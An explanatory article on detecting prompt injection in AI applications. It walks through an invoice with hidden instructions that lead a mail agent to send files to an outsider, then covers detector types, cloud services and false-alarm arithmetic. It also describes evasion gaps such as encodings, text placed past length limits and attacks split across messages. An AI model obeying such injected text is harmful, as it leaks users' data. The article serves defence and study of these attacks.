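# Prompt injection detection as a security feature of deployed AI applications

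## What prompt injection is and what a detector is asked to do

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. That text can be typed into a chat box or contained in an email, web page or document that the application reads. Many companies that deploy such applications run a detector, a separate component that judges whether a piece of text, or an action the model is about to take, shows signs of prompt injection, and flags or blocks it if so.

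The name "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was asked to translate a passage and instead obeyed a command inside it. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that the trick was a security exploit, and proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into a template, so a visitor who types a fragment of command language can get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar solution in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but in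 April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

### An invoice with hidden instructions

An assistant that can read a user's mail, search the user's files and send messages is an agent, meaning an application in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Each action it requests is a tool call. Suppose the user asks it to summarise the invoices that arrived over the weekend. One invoice, from a stranger, looks like an ordinary bill but contains a paragraph that a human reader wouldn't notice. The paragraph tells the assistant to find certain files and send them to an outside address.

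The assistant's tools make this serious. If it could only summarise, the worst outcome would be a false summary. Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), said at a conference that Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) covered that injections once produced bad answers but can now set off a chain of real actions.

Before the model processes the invoice, the application assembles the model's input. It starts with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and then adds the user's request. After the model calls the mail program, the application adds the text of the returned messages, including the hidden paragraph. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its basic operation is to predict the next token from the ones so far.

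Developers put role tags around each stretch of text to label it as system, user, tool output or the model's own writing, and they train models to give the labels different authority. Models are supposed to treat tool output as information and never as commands. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined what these tags do inside a model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained small classifiers to tell the tags apart from the model's internal states. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could only learn the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83 percent with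 every tag removed, and 85 percent with the whole conversation tagged as user text, which shows that the style of the writing outweighed the tags.

This seems to matter for attacks as well as for the classifiers. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that success rose from 2 percent where role confusion in the model's internal states was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. The labels and the training behind them still seem to help. In another of their tests, ordinary injections on a web page succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of runs against most of the models, and in 26 percent against gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues suspect that much of this resistance comes from familiarity with known attack patterns, which would explain why it fails when the pattern is new.

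*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) measures how well a model keeps the two apart. It treats the model as a function with two arguments, one for instructions and one for data. The test places a stray instruction first in one argument and then in the other, and compares the model's outputs. If the model joins the two arguments into one text, the outputs have the same distribution and the separation score is zero. Real models can score anywhere between zero and full separation.

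Researchers have tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. In *ASIDE* (2025), the application declares which tokens are data, and the model applies a fixed rotation to the numerical representation of those tokens, so they differ from instructions from the first step of processing. The evaluation uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, and a model scores well if it follows a stray instruction placed in the instruction part but ignores the same instruction placed in the data part. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a survey of defences by the software company Red Hat, rates the technique as promising but not yet perfect and notes that it requires extra training of the model. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is more pessimistic about all fixes of this kind. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it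 may be worse)* (December 2025) argues that current models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt, and that prompt injection may never have a fix like the one databases have for SQL injection.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies prompt injections by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's own user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the application will read, without needing access to the application itself, and the victim is often the user. The invoice is an indirect injection, and so is a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate.

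Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. They observed that when an application fetches outside text, having the model process it comes close to running a stranger's program. One scenario they listed was a personal assistant that reads emails containing instructions, has access to personal data and can send emails.

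Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which someone gets a model to break its own safety rules, for instance to explain how to make a weapon. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling it "prompt injection". On his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. However, OWASP's 2025 list of risks and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as the security vendor Pillar Security points out. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* adds that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks they mean.

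This distinction matters to a buyer because a filter that looks for dangerous subjects would not flag the invoice. The mail assistant emails files for its user every day, and no safety rule forbids it.

### Four outcomes and two rates

The detector has to decide whether an item is an attack. Genuine invoices are full of instructions, such as "pay by the thirtieth" or "send the confirmation to accounts", so a detector can't simply flag any mail that contains them. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated mail assistant that could send email. Many of the attacks read like routine office mail. The organisers concluded that a detector needs context, such as whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, and whether the action fits what the user asked for.

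Whatever the detector looks at, its decision can turn out in four ways.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with hidden instructions | Attack caught | Attack missed |
| Ordinary invoice | Harmless text flagged (false positive) | Harmless text passed |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose someone tests a detector on 200 poisoned invoices and 10,000 ordinary ones, and it flags 170 of the poisoned invoices and 50 of the ordinary ones. Its detection rate is 85 percent and its false positive rate is 0.5 percent. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are in the user's real mail, which matters a good deal when attacks are rare.

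Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless mail. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. During the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to keep false positives below 5 percent. For a later replay, they raised the threshold of one Microsoft production classifier to 0.99. At that setting, it caught 60 percent of the attacks from the contest's first phase and flagged none of their harmless test emails. Those emails were synthetic, however, and the classifier might well have flagged some real ones.

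The figure of 60 percent also depends on what counts as an attack. For the replay, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted only emails that had made the model call its sending tool. If they had also included attempts that the model ignored, the same classifier at the same threshold could have had quite a different detection rate.

### When the detector misses

An attack that the detector misses can still fail, because the model may not follow the hidden instructions or may carry them out incorrectly. Researchers therefore report a separate measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, whatever defences were running.

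In the first phase of the contest, most emails that evaded detection still failed as attacks. Participants submitted about 371,000 emails, of which some 362,000 reached the model's input and about 180,000 of those went undetected. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails got the model to call the sending tool. About 3,000, fewer than 2 percent of the undetected emails, succeeded in getting it to send the right content to the right address.

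The contest also recorded what the model did with flagged emails, which gives an idea of what the detectors prevented. The model called the tool for 34,000 of the 183,000 detected emails (19 percent), and got every detail right in 21,400 cases. For undetected emails, the tool-call rate was 4 percent. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret the difference as a trade-off: an attacker who rewords an email to evade the detector tends to make it less effective against the model. The difference may come partly from pooling the contest's levels, since some ran no detector, only a technique that marks outside text as data. That technique can reduce tool calls, and it never flags an email.

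Whatever the cause, one cannot estimate attack success by multiplying a detector's miss rate by the rate at which attacks in general work on the model. With the contest's figures, that calculation would predict about 20,000 tool calls among the undetected emails, nearly three times the actual number. The proportions come from two 2024 models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, and would differ for other models. A low success rate per email also doesn't protect against a patient attacker. Participants faced no penalty for failed attempts, and 3,000 emails still got through.

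People have doubted detection since prompt injection was named. In 2022, Willison pointed out that a detector built by prompting a language model also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can include instructions for the detector too. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. NIST lists detection among the available mitigations, but says that current mitigations do not offer full protection and suggests that developers may design their systems assuming that injections will happen.

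Such designs draw on older security controls. Authentication establishes who is making a request, so a stranger cannot log in and give the mail assistant tasks. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and programs the assistant can reach. Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs, so an assistant cannot send mail while summarising invoices.

Several kinds of evidence on detectors are useful for different questions. Arithmetic shows what given rates of missed attacks and false alarms would mean for a service that handles millions of messages. Tests on fixed collections of text show whether a detector recognises known kinds of attack and how often it flags harmless material. Researchers need attackers who adapt to learn how well a detector works against someone trying to evade it. Developers' own measurements cover the products people use,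 but the developers decide what to publish. Attacks and flaws found in deployed products prove that a failure can happen, but usually don't show how often it does.

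## How detectors work and where they sit in an application

Detectors differ mainly in their input. Some examine only the characters of an email, while others use the internal state of the model that processes it, or the action the model proposes next. The input determines which attacks a detector can catch and strongly affects how much it costs to run.

### Pattern rules and perplexity filters

The simplest detector is a list of search patterns. A developer collects phrases from known attacks and writes rules that match them and their close variants. The application checks each incoming email against the list and flags any match. The check takes a fraction of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, costs almost nothing, and leaves a record of which rule matched.

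Pattern rules take no account of meaning, so they would flag a security newsletter that quotes an attack and miss an attack in new words or another language. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for detectors, used a set of rules only as a lower bound for comparison with trained detectors. An attacker can also encode an instruction so that it looks like a random string of letters and digits, which many language models can still decode. An application could decode everything before applying the rules, but AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that attackers can nest several encodings, and that trying to decode them all in real time would add computing overhead and flag legitimate text such as product codes.

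A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model had given every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. The filter computes this number for the whole text or for short stretches of it, and flags anything above a threshold. It is suited to catching attacks that a program builds by trial and error, since these often contain strings no person would write. The hidden paragraph in the invoice is ordinary English, so its perplexity would be low, possibly lower than the perplexity of the part numbers and bank details around it. The filter also needs more computation than pattern matching because a language model has to process every token, although a small model is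 enough. Shire and Kim cite an evaluation of perplexity filtering and automatic paraphrasing by Jain and colleagues, who found that no single approach gave robust protection across attack types.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier learns from examples instead of following written rules. Its developers collect thousands of texts and label each one as an attack or as harmless. They take a small language model already trained on general text, add a final layer with one output per label, and adjust the model's weights until the outputs fit the labels. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. A harmless email with an attack score of 0.1 adds an error of about 0.1, while one with a score of 0.9 adds about 2.3, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

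After training, the classifier gives any new text a score between 0 and 1, which the application compares with its threshold. In an example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit command to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000. The choice of threshold affects how the application treats text that scores in between.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of classifiers that anyone can download. The larger has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the smaller has 22 million. Both build on DeBERTa, a family of small language models from Microsoft. According to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the training data combined harmless web text and prompts, published collections of attacks, synthetic injections, and attacks from tests of earlier versions. Meta also added a penalty to the error measure for extreme raw outputs on harmless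 examples, and credits this with reducing false positives on text unlike the training data. A modified tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, makes it harder for attackers to disguise words by inserting spaces.

Meta defines an attack more narrowly than many buyers might expect. Prompt Guard 2 is supposed to label a text as malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not it could do any harm. The paragraph in the invoice contains a request for the assistant to find some files and send them somewhere. It needn't mention earlier instructions, so it could fall outside what Meta trained the classifier to flag. The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful.

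The security company Protect AI offers a DeBERTa classifier that labels harmless text 0 and injections 1. In its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, Protect AI warns that the classifier does not detect jailbreaks or handle languages other than English, and that it produces false positives on system prompts. The false positives are unsurprising, since a system prompt, like an injection, consists of instructions to a model. If a developer passes the classifier the system prompt along with the untrusted text, such as an invoice, it might flag every request.

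Text classifiers usually work on one piece of text at a time. In Shire and Kim's tests, the detector receives a single string, keeps nothing between requests, and has no access to the main model's output. Fomin (2026) points out in *When Benchmarks Lie* that a text-only interface also omits the tool schema, which describes the agent's tools and their parameters. Such a classifier would give the hidden paragraph the same score whether or not the assistant could send mail.

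### Long texts, latency and price

Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly 2,000 characters of English. For longer texts, Meta recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel. The application can then use the highest segment score as the score for the whole text. If nine of a document's ten segments score 0.01 and the one with the hidden instructions scores 0.98, the highest score would raise a flag at almost any threshold, whereas the average is only 0.11.

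When a document is split into chunks, an instruction that runs across a boundary might look harmless in both halves. Developers can make the chunks overlap to address this, but the detector then has more chunks to score. Each chunk also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a harmless chunk had a 0.5 percent chance of being flagged, and chunks were independent, a harmless document of ten chunks would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one flag.

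In Meta's tests on an A100, a graphics processor common in data centres, the larger model took 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the smaller one took 19.3. The smaller model is considerably worse in languages other than English because the version of DeBERTa it is built on had no multilingual training. Both models are cheap to use. modelcompare.dev's price comparison page, *Prompt Guard 2 86M*, lists the larger one at $0.04 per million tokens from the hosting company Groq, so scanning a million documents of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $200.

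### Judge models

A judge model is a general language model that a developer prompts to act as a detector. The prompt contains a definition of prompt injection, the text to check, and an instruction to answer yes or no or to give a rating. The application extracts the verdict from the model's reply. For a finer score, it can use the probability that the model gave to the word "yes", if the model's supplier provides token probabilities.

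This approach requires no training data, and a developer can change the definition of an attack by editing the prompt. The prompt can also include the user's request and the list of tools, which gives a judge model a chance of recognising that a paragraph in the invoice addresses the assistant, and that summarising invoices does not involve sending files. Abdelnabi and colleagues concluded after their contest with the mail assistant that a detector needs this kind of context.

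Judge models need more compute than classifiers. They are usually many times larger than Prompt Guard 2, and they have to process the developer's prompt as well as the text. A judge model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict may take seconds. The verdict can also depend on how the developer worded the prompt, which is why Fomin tested four versions of a judge prompt on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. According to Fomin, PromptArmor, a 2025 defence for agents, combines a single carefully engineered judge prompt with a later filtering step.

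The more basic problem, which Willison raised in 2022, is that the attacker's text can include instructions for the judge. An attacker can also try to fool a classifier, but a classifier that only outputs a number has no instructions to override.

### Activation probes

An activation probe doesn't process the text itself. It uses numbers that a language model has already computed while processing the text. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, and later layers build on the hidden states of earlier ones. The probe takes the hidden state h from one layer, at one token, and computes

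score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to that sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the total z into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 3 gives 0.95, and −3 gives 0.05.

To train a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the language model, stores the hidden state for each, and finds the values of w and b that best separate attacks from harmless texts. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and it leaves the language model unchanged. Fomin did this with 18 datasets containing 105,000 texts in total. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so training the probe sets 4,097 values, compared with 86 million in the larger version of Prompt Guard 2.

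The developer has to choose which layer and token the probe uses. Fomin used the final layer and the last token of the user's message, whose hidden state can reflect everything before it. No combination was best for every dataset, however. On llmail, a dataset of attack emails, a probe trained without llmail examples classified 71 percent of the emails correctly using that token, but only 29 percent using the last token before the model's reply. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the later token was better, at 65 percent compared with 43 percent. A developer who tuned the probe on one kind of attack could therefore pick a position that works badly for another.

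If the application's own model is processing the email anyway, the probe adds about 4,000 multiplications, which is negligible. It can also use more information than a text classifier, because the hidden state may reflect the system prompt, the tools and the conversation so far. The main restriction is that a probe needs access to the model's hidden states. A company that rents a model over the internet normally receives only the model's output, so it can't use a probe unless the provider runs one on its behalf. The company could run a second, open model to obtain hidden states, but it would then have to pay for that model to process every email.

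### Checks on the proposed action

All of the detectors described so far look for signs of an attack in text. Another kind waits until the model requests a tool call, then checks whether the call fits what the user asked for. The application pauses the call and sends the user's request, the tool's name and the parameters to a checker, which may be a judge model or a set of rules. The checker then allows or cancels the call.

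In the mail example, the user asked for a summary, but the model proposes to send files to a stranger. The main advantage of checking actions is that this mismatch is the same however the attacker worded the hidden paragraph. If the developer also keeps the email's text from the checker, the attacker has much less opportunity to influence the verdict, though some of the attacker's text may still reach the checker in the action's parameters.

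*LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents an open-source framework that checks both text and the agent's behaviour. It uses Prompt Guard 2 to detect attacks in text, and CodeShield to analyse code that the agent has written and try to stop insecure or dangerous code. Agent Alignment Checks, which the paper describes as experimental, audits the agent's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it acts) for signs of injection or of a goal that differs from the user's. This audit might reveal a change of goal before the agent makes any tool call, but the reasoning can quote the attacker's text, so the auditor can be exposed to that text too.

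Some checks at this point don't use the user's request. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* includes sample code that sends each text parameter of a tool call separately to a content filter before the tool runs. The filter doesn't receive the request, so an ordinary email address would probably pass even if the user had never asked to send anything. AWS also suggests simple rules, such as lists of permitted values. A rule that the assistant may send files only to addresses in the company's directory would stop the attack in the invoice without any judgement about language.

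Checking actions also has limits. If the hidden paragraph tells the assistant to report a false bank account number in its summary, the attack needs no tool call beyond reading the mail, so there is no suspicious action to catch. Vague requests are also a problem, because a user who says "deal with my invoices" might want one forwarded to an outside address. Rules cost almost nothing to run, but a judge model adds delay and cost to every tool call, and an agent may make dozens of calls for one request.

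### Three places in the mail assistant

The mail assistant could run a detector on the user's message, the emails that the mail program returns, and each action before taking it. AWS's sample code covers all three with hooks, which are functions that an agent framework runs automatically at set moments.

A detector on the user's message can catch an attack that the user types, which matters for a public chatbot. It misses an attack hidden in the invoice, because the user's message is only an honest request for a summary.

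The hidden paragraph first becomes available when the mail program returns the messages, and a detector placed there can examine them before their text joins the model's input. In its security guidance for agents, AWS calls the retrieval of outside content the most commonly missed surface. Retrieval also brings in most of the text. If the weekend's mail came to forty emails of 1,500 tokens each, the larger Prompt Guard 2 would have to score 120 chunks. At the speeds Meta measured, scoring them one after another would take about 11 seconds, or just over 2 seconds with the smaller model, so it would make sense to process them in parallel.

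Developers should also test that a detector on tool results checks for injections. AWS's sample code submits tool results to the filter under the policies for model output, but the configuration AWS publishes for its prompt attack filter sets a strength only for input. A developer who copied the sample might have a filter that checks tool results for offensive content or personal data but not for injections.

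A check on the action comes last and can still prevent harm if the earlier checks fail. Some products therefore check at several points, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two layers. *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an AWS article copied by HKU SPACE, adds the agent's final answer as another place to secure. A check there would be the last chance to catch the false bank account number.

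### Responses to a flag

A flag only has an effect if the application acts on it. Blocking is the strongest response because the text never reaches the model or the action never runs. Shire and Kim contrast this with a refusal by the model, which a user with a harmless request can sometimes get around by rephrasing it. The user can't recover this way when a detector blocks the input. For example, if a detector wrongly blocks a genuine invoice, the user's summary will omit it, and the user may not find out until the supplier complains.

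How much content a false alarm removes depends on the code. In AWS's sample, the hook for tool results checks all the text a tool returned as one block. If the mail program returned forty emails in one result, a single false alarm would replace all forty with a notice that a guardrail had blocked the content. When the hook for user messages finds a violation, it replaces the agent's whole list of messages with a blocked-request notice, so one false alarm erases the conversation. Developers can limit the damage by checking each email separately and telling the user which ones the application withheld.

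A less disruptive response is to remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest, which requires the detector to locate the passage. A score for a 512-token chunk locates it only to within about 2,000 characters, which in an invoice could include the amount and the due date. Removing too little may leave part of the instruction in place. If the detector flags a harmless passage, the assistant produces a summary that looks complete but isn't, which can be worse than a visible error.

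The application could instead leave the text in place and warn the model that it may contain an outsider's instructions. A false alarm does little harm, though the model might ignore useful information in a genuine email. When the warning is right, safety still depends on the model's ability to resist the instructions, and applications use detectors because that ability is unreliable. Microsoft offers a related technique called spotlighting, which marks every outside document as less trustworthy, not just the flagged ones. It converts the documents to Base64, an encoding that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This uses more tokens, can push large documents over the input limit, and occasionally leads the model to confuse users by mentioning the encoding.

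Asking the user works best for actions, because the application can show exactly which files would go to which address. The user in the example would surely say no. If the flag was wrong, the user only has to click to continue, but users who see many unnecessary questions may stop reading them. Asking doesn't work for an agent that runs overnight, because nobody is there to answer.

The mildest response to a flag is to log it and let the application carry on. False alarms then don't affect users and only take up the time of whoever reviews the log. But logging doesn't stop real attacks, which may succeed before anyone reads the log, so it is useful mostly for trying out a detector. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting in a mode that only records violations, studying how often the filters would have blocked something, and then switching to blocking.

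An application can also base its response on the score. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that returns a score between 0 and 1 and takes no action. The developer might block above 0.95, ask the user between 0.6 and 0.95, and only log anything lower. These thresholds are illustrative, and sensible ones would depend on the application's traffic.

### Detection services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon

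Many developers use a hosted detector instead of running their own. The three largest cloud providers each sell detection as part of a wider set of content filters: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields, Google Cloud's Model Armor and AWS's Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* and the corresponding Microsoft and Google Cloud pages describe these services as follows.

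| | Azure Prompt Shields | Google Model Armor | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated targets | Attacks typed by users; instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages | Prompt injection and jailbreaks, in prompts and responses | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and, in the Standard tier, attempts to extract the system prompt |
| Setting or result | Attack detected: true or false | Flags at high, medium or low confidence | Filter strength: none, low, medium or high |
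| Option without blocking | Annotate | Inspect only | Detect |
| A stated limit | Trained and tested in eight languages | Checks each prompt or response on its own, without the conversation | With some interfaces, checks only text that the developer has tagged |

Microsoft's Prompt Shields provides most clearly for attacks hidden in documents, such as an invoice. It distinguishes them from attacks by users, and lets developers scan for them in both user input and tool responses. Microsoft's list of document attacks includes commands to gather or steal information. AWS defines all the attacks in its filter as user prompts. A developer can still send an email to the filter, but has to set this up deliberately.

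The developer must put tags around the text to check when using two of Bedrock's interfaces for calling a model. Without tags, the filter ignores prompt attacks. The tags keep the system prompt out of the check, since it can resemble an attack. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* suggests that an application that retrieves search results from trusted documentation may need to check only the user's query. That is reasonable if no outsider can edit the documentation, but in an application that reads a mailbox, it would leave an emailed invoice unchecked.

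Length limits can create a similar gap. Google Cloud's Model Armor has a limit of 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters, for prompt injection detection. If a text is longer and the filter finds nothing, the service reports that it skipped detection rather than that the text is clean. An application that blocks only on a positive match would let the text through, and an attacker who controls a long document could put the injected instructions at the end. Model Armor also skips files larger than 4 megabytes. A careful developer would treat a skipped check as a failure, or split the text.

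The limit for Prompt Shields is much lower. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, which dates from the service's preview period, gives a limit of 10,000 characters for a prompt and another 10,000 in total for up to five documents. TrueFoundry, whose software connects applications to the service, also gives a limit of 10,000 characters per request and says longer prompts fail unless they are split into chunks. The developer can at least see from a failed request that Prompt Shields has not checked the text, but the mail assistant would need many requests to check a weekend's invoices.

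Google Cloud discloses several gaps in Model Armor's screening. It doesn't decode Base64 or other encodings, and it can't process audio or video. It screens text in PDF and Word files but not embedded images, so it would miss instructions in a picture within a PDF invoice. Because it handles each prompt separately, it could also miss an attack spread over several messages that each look harmless.

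The providers leave the remaining decisions to their customers. Google Cloud suggests starting with a medium confidence threshold for prompt injection, and using a high one for applications where false positives would be especially disruptive. Even in blocking mode, Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the calling service has to block the text. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* says the service may miss attacks or flag legitimate prompts, and that developers should always add further layers of validation. AWS's *Prompt injection security* says AWS secures the underlying infrastructure, while customers are responsible for the security of their own applications.

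## What error rates imply at production scale

A developer who sets a detector's threshold needs to know how many flags to expect each day and how many of them will be real attacks. Both numbers depend on the base rate, the share of traffic that consists of attacks, as well as on the detection rate and the false positive rate.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Let π be the base rate, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Out of all the items that the detector checks, a share πt are attacks that it flags, and a share (1 − π)f are harmless items that it flags. The share of flags that are real attacks, known as precision, is therefore

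πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a company runs the mail assistant for many customers. Its detector checks a million items a day, ten of which are attacks, and catches 90 percent of attacks. A real developer could rarely measure the base rate this precisely. The detector flags nine attacks a day whatever its false positive rate, but the number of false alarms varies greatly with that rate.

| False positive rate | Real attacks flagged per day | Harmless items flagged per day | Precision |
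|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, someone who reviewed every flag would look at more than 1,100 harmless items for each attack they found. A better detection rate would hardly help, because catching all ten attacks instead of nine would still leave 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent would make precision almost ten times higher.

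In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the same formula to software that searches computer logs for signs of intruders. He assumed a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion record, its false positive rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of the alarms were real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

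*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about prompt injection detectors and tests them at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. It also points out that the base rate depends on where the detector runs. A company that supplies a model to many customers handles a huge volume of ordinary chat, in which users have little reason to attack themselves. If it ran one detector on everything, almost all the flagged chat would be harmless. An application that checks only outside documents avoids this source of false alarms.

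Standard tests tend to overstate a detector's precision in production because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. None varied that share. Shire and Kim calculated how the precision of a DeBERTa classifier they had trained would change with the base rate. With the same threshold, precision was 89 percent when there was one attack for every nine harmless items and 7 percent when there was one for every 999. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.3 percent, which few people would notice in a balanced test.

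Many papers summarise a detector with its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor precision. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2 percent of an agent's sessions were attacks, only 7.6 percent of the sessions it flagged would be attacks. That figure ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent depending on how many of the harmless sessions were difficult cases. A detector's false positive rate therefore depends on its traffic, so a developer can't assume that a published rate will apply to their own.

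A developer can improve precision by checking fewer things. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defences against faked audio and video, recommends checking only at high-value decision points, because attacks are a larger share of the items there. Suppose only 5,000 of the mail assistant's million items lead it to propose sending something outside the company, and all ten attacks are among them. A check on those proposals that catches 90 percent of attacks, with a false positive rate of 1 percent, would raise nine true flags and about 50 false ones, for a precision of 15 percent. But this check would miss an attack that only falsifies a summary.

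Another option is to send flagged items to a slower, more expensive detector before blocking anything. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for cases in which a detector is uncertain. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 but miss roughly one of the nine attacks. But two classifiers trained on similar data would probably make many of the same mistakes, and both might flag a newsletter that quotes an attack.

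### Many checks in one task

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because one task can involve hundreds of checks. If each check on harmless material has a probability f of raising a flag, and the checks are independent, the probability that at least one of n checks raises a flag is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 200 checks, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent gives an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and a rate of 1 percent gives an 87 percent chance. If every flag stopped the agent, most long tasks would fail for no reason at the 1 percent rate. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.026 percent, or 1 in 3,900.

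In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A detector might flag every fifth document when an agent works on a security team's files, and none when an agent books travel. If 5 percent of tasks were like the security team's and the rest never triggered a flag, the average false positive rate would still be 1 percent, but only about 5 percent of 200-check tasks would have a false alarm. The formula would overestimate that share. The total number of false alarms would still be the same as if they were spread evenly, though, and the security team could hardly use the agent.

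It is therefore better to count affected tasks directly, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does by reporting the share of harmless tasks in which a detector flags at least one tool output. Some detectors also let errors on individual steps add up in their verdict on a whole session. AlignmentCheck, LlamaFirewall's tool for auditing an agent's behaviour, flags a session if it flags any step. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with an open Llama model on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. It ranked the sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.930, but at an attack rate of 2 percent, fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct.

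### Repeated attempts by an attacker

By the same formula, if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300. Developers' own tests, covered in a later section, also show the chance of success rising with more attempts.

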